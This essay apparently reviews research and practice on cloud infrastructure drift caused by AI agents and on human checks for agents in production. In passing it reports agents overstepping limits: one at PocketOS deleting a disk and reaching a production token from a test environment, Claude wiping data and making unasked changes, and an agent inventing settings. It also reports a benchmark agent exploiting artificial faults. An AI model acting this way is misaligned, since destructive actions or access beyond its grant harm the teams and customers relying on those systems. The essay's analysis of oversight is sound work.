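One response is to rank drift by how much it matters. Bhagvanthakur's program, tfdrift, runs Terraform and sorts the differences it finds into four levels by severity. Changes to access rules are critical, changes to machine types or encryption are high, and changes to labels are low. In a test environment with 847 resources, Bhagvanthakur made 62 changes, of which 34 were routine autoscaling and 8 affected security. Reporting only the top two levels cut the alerts from 62 to 17 and kept 7 of the 8 security changes. The paper gives this as 94%, but seven out of eight is 87.5%, and eight changes are too few for either percentage to be reliable.

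Ranking drift helps when there is a lot of it, but a general rule can't account for what a particular team relies on. The paper gives a change in an autoscaling group's desired capacity as an example of harmless drift that users may want to ignore, but Friday evening's emergency fix was that kind of change. Label changes rank lowest, but the script for keeping five web servers counted them by their `Role` label, so removing one label would make it start an unnecessary server. tfdrift also can't report a server that Terraform doesn't track, because it gets its information from Terraform's plan.

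Monitoring can also fail for mundane reasons. In the experiment, tfdrift at first could not scan 80% of the workspaces because files with their input values were missing. Once tfdrift could find these files automatically, 85% of scans succeeded. A team that sees no alerts should therefore check that the scans are running.

### Turning an API log back into code

NSync, the system that Yang and colleagues presented in October 2025, starts from the provider's log, because that log covers changes from every interface. It uses a language model to work out what changed and then to edit the Terraform files to match. For the two servers that the agent launched separately, it would work roughly like this:

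1. NSync discards requests that only read information, such as the two commands that listed servers. It also removes timestamps and failed retries.
2. A model labels each remaining request as a create, delete, update, attach or detach. The launch becomes two creates, and the connection to the load balancer becomes two attaches. Fixed keywords would not be reliable here, because a request called `CreateTags` updates an existing resource.
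3. Simple rules reduce the list to its lasting effects. If somebody attaches a disk and later detaches it, for example, the two events cancel out.
4. An agent edits the configuration files and adds instructions for importing the new servers into Terraform's state.
5. The agent runs a read-only report that lists the remaining differences and where they belong in the code. It also reviews its own edits, and repeats both steps until it is satisfied.
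6. After a success, it can save what it learned about the project for next time.

The agent cannot test its patch by applying it, since that would change the live system. Terraform's ordinary plan is also a poor guide, because it treats the files as correct and lists the changes that would undo the drift. A general-purpose agent that relied on this output sometimes concluded that it should apply the old configuration. In the sale example, that would have removed the extra capacity.

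To test NSync, the researchers created 372 cases of drift in five public Terraform projects with between 47 and 1,930 resources. Most of the cases came from AWS's own instructions for routine operations. For each case, a model wrote a changed version of the project's code, and the researchers deployed it from a separate workspace so that the original files had no record of the change. The changed version then served as the correct answer for judging NSync's patch. A patch passed if Terraform, checking it against that answer, found no changes to make except importing the new resources.

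All three agents in the comparison used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The last column below shows what the success rate within three tries would be if every try at every case had the same independent chance, using the pass@k formula:

| Agent | One try | Within three tries | Expected from independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| General agent | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| NSync without saved lessons | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
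| NSync with saved lessons | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The paper's introduction puts 0.95 and 0.80 close together, but they belong to different versions of NSync.

All three agents did worse over three tries than they would have if the tries had been independent, which suggests that their failures cluster in hard cases, where running the agent again is unlikely to help. The general agent failed all three tries in about 108 of the 372 cases, compared with about 49 if the tries had been independent. For the full version of NSync, the figures are about 11 and 3. Differences in difficulty between projects don't fully explain the general agent's result. On one project, its success rate was 0.38 for a single try and 0.57 within three, when independent tries would have given 0.76.

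A team also can't rely on the three-try figure, because it has no correct answer to check the three patches against. Running a plan on each patch will expose a wrong setting on a resource that Terraform manages, but the plan will look clean if the patch leaves out a new server altogether. The single-try rate of 0.80 is closer to what a team would experience, and it means that one patch in five is wrong. Newer models would probably do better.

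The remaining errors were mostly technical, such as reversing the two halves of an identifier when importing a resource. The report of remaining differences contributed most to accuracy. The researchers tested NSync with parts removed on only one project, where accuracy within three tries fell from 0.98 to 0.60 without this report. Removing the steps that summarise the log left accuracy at 0.98, but the agent used more text.

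The test cases may be cleaner than real drift. The researchers introduced each one by deploying working Terraform code, averaging about ten changes per case. An agent repairing a live system might try several fixes, leave some half finished and work alongside an engineer doing the same.

### When the tools give wrong answers

Any drift checker depends on the tools it uses to inspect the system. If a log query times out and returns nothing, an agent could conclude that nobody has changed anything. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that tests whether server 1 is reachable by looking up its address in a list. If the address now belongs to another machine, the test succeeds and the agent reports that server 1 is healthy.

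RIVA divides the work between two agents. A verifying agent decides which properties of the system to verify, and a second agent devises and runs the checks. The verifying agent may not reach a conclusion until it has results from a set number of different checks, normally two. This rule is based on the assumption that two tools are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

The researchers tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, a Microsoft benchmark in which agents detect, locate and explain faults in cloud applications. These are general diagnosis tasks, not cases of drift. To simulate an unreliable tool, they made either the log tool or the metrics tool return empty text. The average success rates were:

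| Agent | Working tools | Empty logs | Empty metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| General agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, one check required | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, two checks required | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, three checks required | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Abuzakuk and colleagues summarise this as an improvement from 27.3% to 50.0% when a tool is faulty. But the faulty tools hardly hurt the general agent, and RIVA did better with faulty tools than with working ones. The researchers suggest that on the easiest tasks, losing the long and distracting logs helped the general agent concentrate on the metrics. The results therefore support checking things twice, but they are weak evidence of how much damage an unreliable tool does. The researchers attribute most of the gain with working tools to the division of labour between RIVA's two agents. Yet the version that required only one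 check had the same two agents and did no better than the general agent, so the second check was probably essential.

RIVA scored zero with three checks because the benchmark didn't offer three different ways to verify the same thing, and the agents kept looking until they ran out of steps. Two checks can also share a weakness. If both tools use the same outdated list of addresses, the second will confirm the first one's mistake. For drift, the provider's log and a direct query of the resources would be a more independent pair. NSync relies on the log to discover new resources, so an incomplete log could hide the same changes that Terraform misses.

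### Coordinating changes before they happen

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* that repairing drift afterwards is too late, because systems like NSync act only once the code and the cloud have diverged. By then, two agents may already have undone each other's work.

In one example, one agent has to delete a server for good while another has to replace it by deleting it and building a new one. If the replacing agent deletes the server first, the other agent's request fails because the server is gone, but that agent keeps retrying and eventually deletes the replacement. If the deleting agent goes first, the replacing agent finds no server and builds a new one that shouldn't exist. The result depends on timing, and neither agent can tell from the error messages what the other is trying to do.

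Li and colleagues are building CloudWeaver, a layer between the agents and the cloud API. It checks each request against other work in progress, then forwards it, delays it, or refuses it and explains the conflict. It also keeps a history of who changed each resource, how and why, which a reconciliation tool could use instead of guessing.

So far the evidence for CloudWeaver is a single trial with six Azure operations. When the operations ran all at once, five succeeded in about 18 seconds and one failed because it clashed with another. CloudWeaver completed all six in about 26 seconds, compared with 33 seconds when they ran one at a time. The trial didn't involve agents with conflicting aims, and any change that bypassed CloudWeaver would still cause drift.

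### Does merging the patch authorise the change?

NSync's results suggest that a program can often put the end state of an agent's work back into code. That makes the work repeatable, but it doesn't show that anyone approved it. Yang and colleagues use "intent" to mean the net change to the system, such as two more servers. The log doesn't contain the reason for the change, and NSync treats account details as noise when it works out what changed. It also drops changes that cancel out, even ones an auditor would want to know about. If someone attached the customer database's disk to another server for an hour and copied it, no drift would remain and the patch would not mention it.

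NSync is also built on the assumption that every change it detects should stay. The researchers recognise that some drift should be reversed, but leave the problem of telling which to future work. Suppose an agent opens a server's login port to the whole internet while debugging and forgets to close it. If Terraform manages the firewall rules, the next apply will close the port. But if a reconciliation agent writes the open port into the files first and a reviewer merges the patch, Terraform will keep the port open, and will reopen it if an engineer later closes it by hand.

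The reviewer might well miss this, because the patch accurately describes the running system, the plan shows no changes, and the site has been working that way for weeks. A mistake can get past the reviewer in the same way. The agent that launched the two web servers left off their `Role` label. If the files give every web server that label, only changing `count` to 5 would fail the NSync test, because Terraform would still plan to add the missing labels. To pass, a patch would have to describe those two servers without the label.

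A patch can also introduce new errors. *IaC-Guard-V* (2026), a paper on security repairs to IaC, says that AI-written repairs may look correct, but that nobody had studied whether they fix the intended problem without creating new vulnerabilities.

Reversing all drift automatically would avoid making unwanted changes permanent, but it would also remove the emergency capacity, as happened to Reddit's manual change. Someone has to decide case by case, and they need more information than the net change alone. A more useful pull request would attach the original log entries, showing who made each change and when, and the ticket or transcript that explains it. The reviewer could then treat the patch as a late request for approval and ask the person responsible whether the port still needs to be open.

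Such a review works only while the evidence exists. If the team reconciles the open port after four months, AWS's log history and Claude Code's transcript will both have expired under the default settings. The revision history will show who wrote and approved the patch, but the team may have no record of who opened the port.

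## When should agents be allowed to act directly, and under what arrangements?

A rule that agents may change production only through code would prevent much of this drift, because every change would begin in a file that someone can review. Whether this benefit outweighs the rule's drawbacks depends partly on what the code is for, and people who build these systems disagree about that.

### Does code matter more when agents write it?

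Kief Morris, who wrote a book on the subject, thinks it does. On his website, Infrastructure as Code, he describes using Claude to build AWS infrastructure for his own copy of the OpenClaw agent. He found that Claude needed several tries to find a working command, wiped data and configuration, and replaced a solid implementation with a slower, less reliable one when asked for a minor change.

With code, the agent can improve an existing version instead of starting over each time. Morris can check the files before deploying them, test a change on a disposable replica, and rebuild the system if he ruins it, provided he has also automated how its data is stored. When he moved to a new AWS account, Claude copied the relevant parts from the old repository. This is one engineer's experience with a private project, and he adds that code alone doesn't make an agent reliable enough.

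mkdev's *Terraform in the AI Agents Age*, from a consultancy, gives another reason to keep the code. Its author runs dozens of agent sessions at once, many on the same files, and Terraform's locking keeps one session from interfering with another.

The usual argument for letting agents act directly is that an agent can call the cloud API itself, so nobody needs to maintain thousands of lines of Terraform. Firefly, which sells IaC software, presents this argument in order to reject it. sjramblings' *Is Infrastructure as Code the Next Abstraction to Fall?*, a practitioner's blog post, takes it more seriously but ends up listing what direct API calls lack, including a record of what exists and a preview of what will change. The post also claims that reverting a file is more reassuring at 2 a.m. than asking an agent to undo its work. That holds for a changed setting, but reverting a file would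 not have restored the lost DataTalks.Club homework.

Two companies that sell alternatives to IaC make a better case against it. StackQL's *From IaC to Agentic Infrastructure* accepts that IaC works well when changes arrive in reviewed batches and the managed files cover everything important. But it argues that agents work continuously and in parallel, and need to query resources that nobody declared. ConfigHub's founders, including Kubernetes veteran Brian Grant, object to the tooling between the files and the running system. One of them told theCUBE Research that the industry has built "a Rube Goldberg machine that produces config", and that engineers can hardly trace a fault to the change that caused it.

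Together these criticisms make a strong argument. The approved file may be several processing steps away from what runs, it covers only part of the system, and it goes out of date between runs. An agent that queries the cloud directly avoids these problems. But the agent can only learn from the cloud that a port is open, not whether the team wants it open. To check that, it needs a separate description of the intended system, which somebody has to maintain. ConfigHub's own product keeps one, though ConfigHub (2025) proposes storing it as data that programs can query and update in bulk. The criticism is therefore of how IaC stores and applies that description, not of the need for one.

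In an example from the two Microsoft engineers who expect policies to replace code as the authoritative record, an agent would read an approved network diagram, create only the networks it allows, and file evidence of what it did. The weakness is that a policy limits what may exist without specifying what should. A rule that permits web servers doesn't specify whether the shop needs three or five. The engineers also want to put many of the guardrails in the agent's instructions, which an agent can misread, although Azure Policy would still block forbidden resources at the end. Microsoft sells Azure and the Copilot agents this plan would use, but the two say the views are their own.

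Gartner's *From IaC to Agentic Infrastructure Platform Engineering* (2026) goes further. It announces a talk on 10 December about agents that "interpret intent, self-heal and optimize in real-time", but offers no evidence that they can do this. The nearest existing product is Spacelift's Intent. tianpan.co's *Infrastructure-as-Intent* recommends Intent for prototypes and development environments, but considers traditional IaC safer for complex production systems. Spacelift stands to gain from either approach, because it sells tools for managing Terraform code as well as Intent, which does without that code.

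### The cost of checking

In July 2026 Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, held a retreat for people who build software or advise on it. *The Argument Underneath the Arguments* (Morris, 2026) reports broad agreement there that agents are good at noticing and diagnosing production problems but that people don't yet trust them to choose the remedy. Some participants thought agents could eventually repair certain kinds of faults on their own. Others wanted agents to offer a person several fixes to choose from. A third group objected to that too, because a confident proposal influences the person judging it.

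Morris also describes a team that gives its agent far more freedom. A person approves the plan, the agent does the work, and a person reviews the result. The team makes a tool for engineers with clear inputs and outputs, so it can easily test whether the result is right. The operations people had no such check, and a mistake would have done them more harm. Morris concludes that both groups were right about their own situation, and that an easy, reliable check on the outcome justifies giving an agent more freedom.

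This is more useful than a general rule about trusting agents, because a team can examine it one operation at a time. Morris's example of safe automation is a managed database that enlarges its own disk. It has worked for years without human approval because the provider put a lot of effort into making that one narrow action reliable. For agents, he recommends starting with well-understood situations and a short list of permitted actions, then gradually widening the list.

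### A failing payment service at 3 a.m.

Suppose an online shop's payment service starts failing at 3 a.m. The evening before, someone edited a configuration file and cut the service's limit on database connections from 100 to 10. Ten were enough until a rush of overnight orders. A restart helps for a few minutes, but the lasting fix is to restore the old value. An agent with read access finds the cause in 15 minutes.

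The table compares four ways to proceed from there. The times are invented, based on 10 minutes to wake an engineer and get a decision, and 15 minutes for the pipeline to run.

| Arrangement | Further delay | Record | Worst outcome | What the team must build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes code, pipeline applies it | 25 minutes | Pull request, plan, approval | Tired reviewer approves a wrong change, or the pipeline is down too | Fast pipeline, reviewer on call |
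| Agent picks a pre-approved operation | 2 minutes alone, 12 with approval | Operation, parameters and result in a separate log | Valid operation on the wrong target | The operations, with limits and checks |
| Agent acts under break-glass access | 13 minutes | Grant of access, provider's log, transcript | Anything the credentials allow | Expiring credentials, alerts, a compulsory follow-up |
| Agent experiments in a disposable copy | 30 minutes, plus one of the routes above | Test results and the change that follows | Fix works only in the copy, or the agent reaches the real system | Code for the copy, realistic load, isolation |

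Assuming that the agent finds the right cause is optimistic. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a 2026 conference talk about using Claude to keep Anthropic's own services running, Alex Palcuie calls Claude superhuman at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve, it traced a burst of errors to about 200 accounts that were all sending exactly 22 images. It then found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same way and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have filed a bug report and investigated no further.

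But Claude also repeatedly misdiagnosed one common failure. When Anthropic's servers lose a cache of earlier computations, they have to redo the work, and the number of requests on the graph doubles. Claude attributed the rise to demand and recommended more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. A note in its instructions fixed that case, but he expects Claude to mistake correlation for cause in others, and Anthropic still has people on call.

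### Proposing code

For the payment service, the agent opens a pull request that changes 10 back to 100. The on-call engineer reads the one-line change and the plan. Afterwards the file matches the running system, so nobody has to reconcile them.

Anthropic's team for continuous integration, the automated testing of new code, mostly works this way. *Claude on call* reports that Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and that the fixes it contributes are most often pull requests that the on-call engineer reviews, merges and deploys. In one case, about 44 tests had stopped running, and Claude found that someone had switched on a feature flag that morning. A colleague switched it off at the on-call engineer's request, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal. The article advertises an Anthropic product, and a failure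 in this system delays the company's own engineers, not its customers.

Regulated firms have taken similar steps. EY's tax platform team told TechTarget that it sets spending and quality limits in the cloud platform itself, because instructions to an agent "only go so far". At the medical device company whose agent invented settings, every engineer must now be able to explain what each setting in the code does in AWS.

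### Choosing from a fixed menu

In the second arrangement, the agent selects a predefined operation, "roll back the last configuration release", and fills in the name of the payment service. It can't write its own commands. Someone still has to correct the file, or the next release will bring the 10 back.

Google built the foundations for such arrangements before it had AI agents. Its Zero Touch Prod project requires every production change to come from automation, pass a software check beforehand, or go through recorded emergency access. Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) presented it in *Zero Touch Prod* as protection against typing errors, tests accidentally run on live systems, and malicious insiders. By Google's estimate, the project could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages Google evaluated, a substantial share for one measure.

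One of its tools, the Tool Proxy, stands between engineers and the servers:

1. An engineer sends a command to the proxy instead of to the server.
2. The proxy logs the request and checks whether the engineer's group may run that tool.
3. For a sensitive command, it waits until a member of a second group approves.
4. It runs the command and returns the result.

Except in emergencies, the servers accept administrative connections only through a proxy. This produces a log outside the requester's control and involves a second person, both of which an agent in an engineer's terminal usually lacks. Google notes that the proxy costs money to maintain, can fail and block everyone, attracts attackers, and depends on access rules that may contain errors. Some engineers would also rather connect directly.

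Google has since applied similar controls to agents. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes AI Operator, an agent that is the first to respond to alerts. It resolves minor incidents alone, but a person has to accept its proposals for critical operations. Every action goes through a gateway called Actus, which does a dry run, confirms that the action relates to an open incident and checks for conflicting work. If the risk is unusually high, Actus withdraws the agent's permission to act alone and asks a human. Engineers can also pause all agents' actions at once with a "red button".

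AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but the paper gives no success rate for the repairs it makes alone. The paper's clearest result comes from a controlled comparison, in which showing engineers an AI-written hypothesis about the cause cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. Google has therefore published better evidence for using agents to advise engineers than for letting them make repairs alone.

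An agent limited to a fixed menu of actions also needs a way to propose code changes when those actions fail. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes a simulated outage in which Google's Gemini picks a restart from a closed set of standard remedies and an engineer approves it. When the restart fails, Gemini traces the fault to a recent configuration release and writes a code change, which goes through review and an automated rollout.

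A menu also doesn't guarantee safety. The 2017 S3 outage began when someone following an approved playbook entered one wrong input. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a small pilot study of agents configuring networks, found that higher-level operations made agents more successful and cheaper to run but did not change how often they harmed neighbouring systems. The separation between customers' networks limited the damage. A rollback operation for the payment service should therefore be technically unable to change any other service.

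*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) gives the agent more freedom but no command line. The agent combines seven basic actions into a repair plan, and a separate program checks the plan's scope and conflicts before anything runs. If the program rejects the plan, it reports which rule the plan broke, and the agent can try again up to three times. This covers more faults than a list of ready-made remedies, but the checking program has to detect dangerous combinations of actions as well as dangerous individual actions.

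At a Red Hat conference session covered by TechTarget, TD Bank vice president Drew Yates said it was "not open season" for agents. He would probably start by letting an agent choose which path a job should take, while the bank's existing automation carries it out.

### Emergency access

When no approved operation fits, the engineer can give the agent payment-service credentials that expire after half an hour, and the agent changes the value directly. The file still contains the old value of 10, so the team needs a ticket that stays open until someone merges the correction. A tool like NSync could draft the correction.

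The agent also has broad permissions and faces an unexpected obstacle, the conditions in which agents have done the most harm. At PocketOS, an agent met a credentials problem and deleted a disk. Emergency credentials should therefore exclude deletion unless the engineer adds it for a stated reason. Break-glass access also doesn't save much time. In the example, it takes 13 minutes and a pre-approved operation with human approval takes 12, because most of the delay is in waking somebody. Its advantage is that it covers faults nobody anticipated.

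Companies disagree about whose credentials an agent should use. Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google say an agent must have its own identity and must not hold its developer's standing permissions, because with those permissions a single bad prompt could bring down services worldwide. At Anthropic, Claude has its own service account for investigations, but one engineer also built a separate agent that runs with his permissions and gradually turns feature flags up or down while it watches for problems. Flags are easy to turn back, so this is less risky than it sounds. Google's rule is still the better default, since the engineer's permissions probably cover more than flags.

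### A disposable copy

The last arrangement gives the agent complete freedom in a temporary copy of the payment service. The agent builds the copy, tries different values and discards the copy when it has an answer. The answer then has to reach production by another route.

The copy might be useless for this fault. Ten connections are enough for a test environment with no customers, so the service would look healthy unless the team could reproduce the overnight load. A test environment can also fail to isolate the agent from the real system. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment when it found a token for the real one.

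A copy is more helpful for work that isn't urgent. Vega, a British fintech firm, lets developers shape infrastructure with Spacelift Intent in an AWS playground. Its head of platform told TechTarget that once developers are happy with the design, the tool can deploy the same resources to the next environment deterministically. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that first tests each countermeasure on a model of the current network. The test is meant to catch errors such as quarantining the only working name server, which would stop every other machine from looking up the addresses it needs. Keeping such a model up to date is expensive, but the agent doesn't have to wait for a copy during an incident.

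### Can an agent undo its own work?

A team could let an agent act with fewer checks beforehand if the agent could reliably reverse its mistakes. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of agents designed around this idea. The system treats a repair as a transaction, a group of steps that either all take effect or have no effect.

STRATUS first measures how badly the system is doing. The severity μ of a state *s* is

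μ(*s*) = *w*₁·|*A*| + *w*₂·|*V*| + *w*₃·|*L*|

where |*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| the number of broken service guarantees, |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights *w* set how much each counts. A complete outage has infinite severity. A repair then goes as follows:

1. The repair agent records the current state.
2. It runs up to 20 commands and puts each change on a stack, a list that the system reads from the top down.
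3. It measures the severity again. If the severity is no higher than before, the changes stay.
4. Otherwise an undo agent works down the stack and reverses each change, starting with the latest.

In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a faulty machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the result. In another, installing a faulty version of a program raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then 30, so STRATUS restores the original state at 15. Each repair therefore ends with severity no higher than when it began, so severity can't exceed its starting value after any number of repairs.

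Chen and colleagues tested this on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, using GPT-4o:

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Retries with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

Retrying without undoing a failed repair hardly helped, presumably because the agent then had two problems to solve. But AIOpsLab's own agent solved six of the 13 problems with the same model and no undo, so comparing STRATUS with and without undo probably overstates how much undo would help another agent. On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 50% of 18 problems and the reference agent solved 9.2%. That result is weaker than it looks, because in eight of the problems STRATUS exploited artificial faults that disappeared after a restart, and a restart wouldn't fix a wrong setting on a real system.

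The guarantee holds only if undo restores the earlier state exactly and no other agent changes the system in the meantime. STRATUS can schedule its own agents one at a time, but it can't stop an engineer from logging in. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that restoring a saved file can erase a colleague's later work. Customers also experience the severity of 30 until STRATUS reverses it.

The score can also miss serious harm. If unprocessed orders pile up in a queue and trigger an alert, an agent that deletes the orders clears the alert and lowers the severity. STRATUS is supposed to refuse actions it can't reverse or make them reversible, for example by moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. But Chen and colleagues concede that its rules may not catch every destructive action, and that it remains difficult to exactly undo changes to an application's own data or interactions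 with outside systems. For example, if the payment service charges a customer twice during a failed repair, restoring the old configuration doesn't return the money.

Someone would have to issue a refund, a new action that compensates for the first. SagaLLM, another research system, plans such compensating actions when it sets up the work and runs them in reverse order after a failure. *POLAR* (2026) objects that neither SagaLLM nor STRATUS sets out the recovery path in a form that people can inspect beforehand, so they can audit a rollback only after it has run. The agent in *SENTINEL-RL* comes closer to allowing this inspection, because it attaches a reversal script to the incident ticket with every action it proposes. It may take only reversible actions without a person's approval.

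Few systems do any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works and reversal of effects outside the agent in even fewer. *Can You Undo It?* describes a more modest approach, a classifier that sorts actions into five classes of recoverability before they run and by default asks for approval in three of them. The classifier doesn't make or test backups, so a file edit is recoverable only if the team has a saved copy.

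### Does requiring code slow recovery?

Opponents of a code-only rule argue that it prolongs outages and teaches engineers to bypass the process. In the payment example, the outage lasts 40 minutes under the rule and 28 with break-glass access, which matters to a shop that loses sales every minute. A team whose pipeline takes two hours would have a much stronger reason to bypass it, and the engineers whom Yang and colleagues interviewed named incidents as a main reason for doing so. The interviews don't show how much more often people would bypass a stricter rule, but Google evidently expected resistance. It works with engineers to make sure they can reach their systems through break-glass access in an emergency.

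The objection is therefore a good reason not to require code for everything, but it doesn't justify giving agents open-ended access. Google separates mitigation, which stops the harm to users, from repair, which removes the cause. An agent can roll back a release or move traffic elsewhere immediately through an approved operation, and the code change can wait until customers are no longer waiting. In the example, an agent allowed to run the rollback on its own restores the service 11 minutes sooner than one with break-glass access. A team that keeps using break-glass access for the same fault could build an approved operation for it.

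Rollback may become less dependable as agents write more code. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that when dozens of changes go out in quick succession, returning to yesterday's version can also remove a security fix made this morning. They recommend feature flags, which let a team switch off one faulty change and leave the rest in place. The team has to add these flags before an incident.

Faster recovery by agents may also leave people with less practice. Palcuie worries that engineers who merely approve Claude's fixes will learn less from incidents, and that junior staff will miss the easy ones on which he and his colleagues trained. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that don't scale, and want engineers to design the safeguards instead. But Google's own system hands an incident to a human when AI Operator can't find the cause, and those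 incidents will tend to be the hardest. A team could reserve some routine incidents for people to handle by hand, though recovery from them would be slower.
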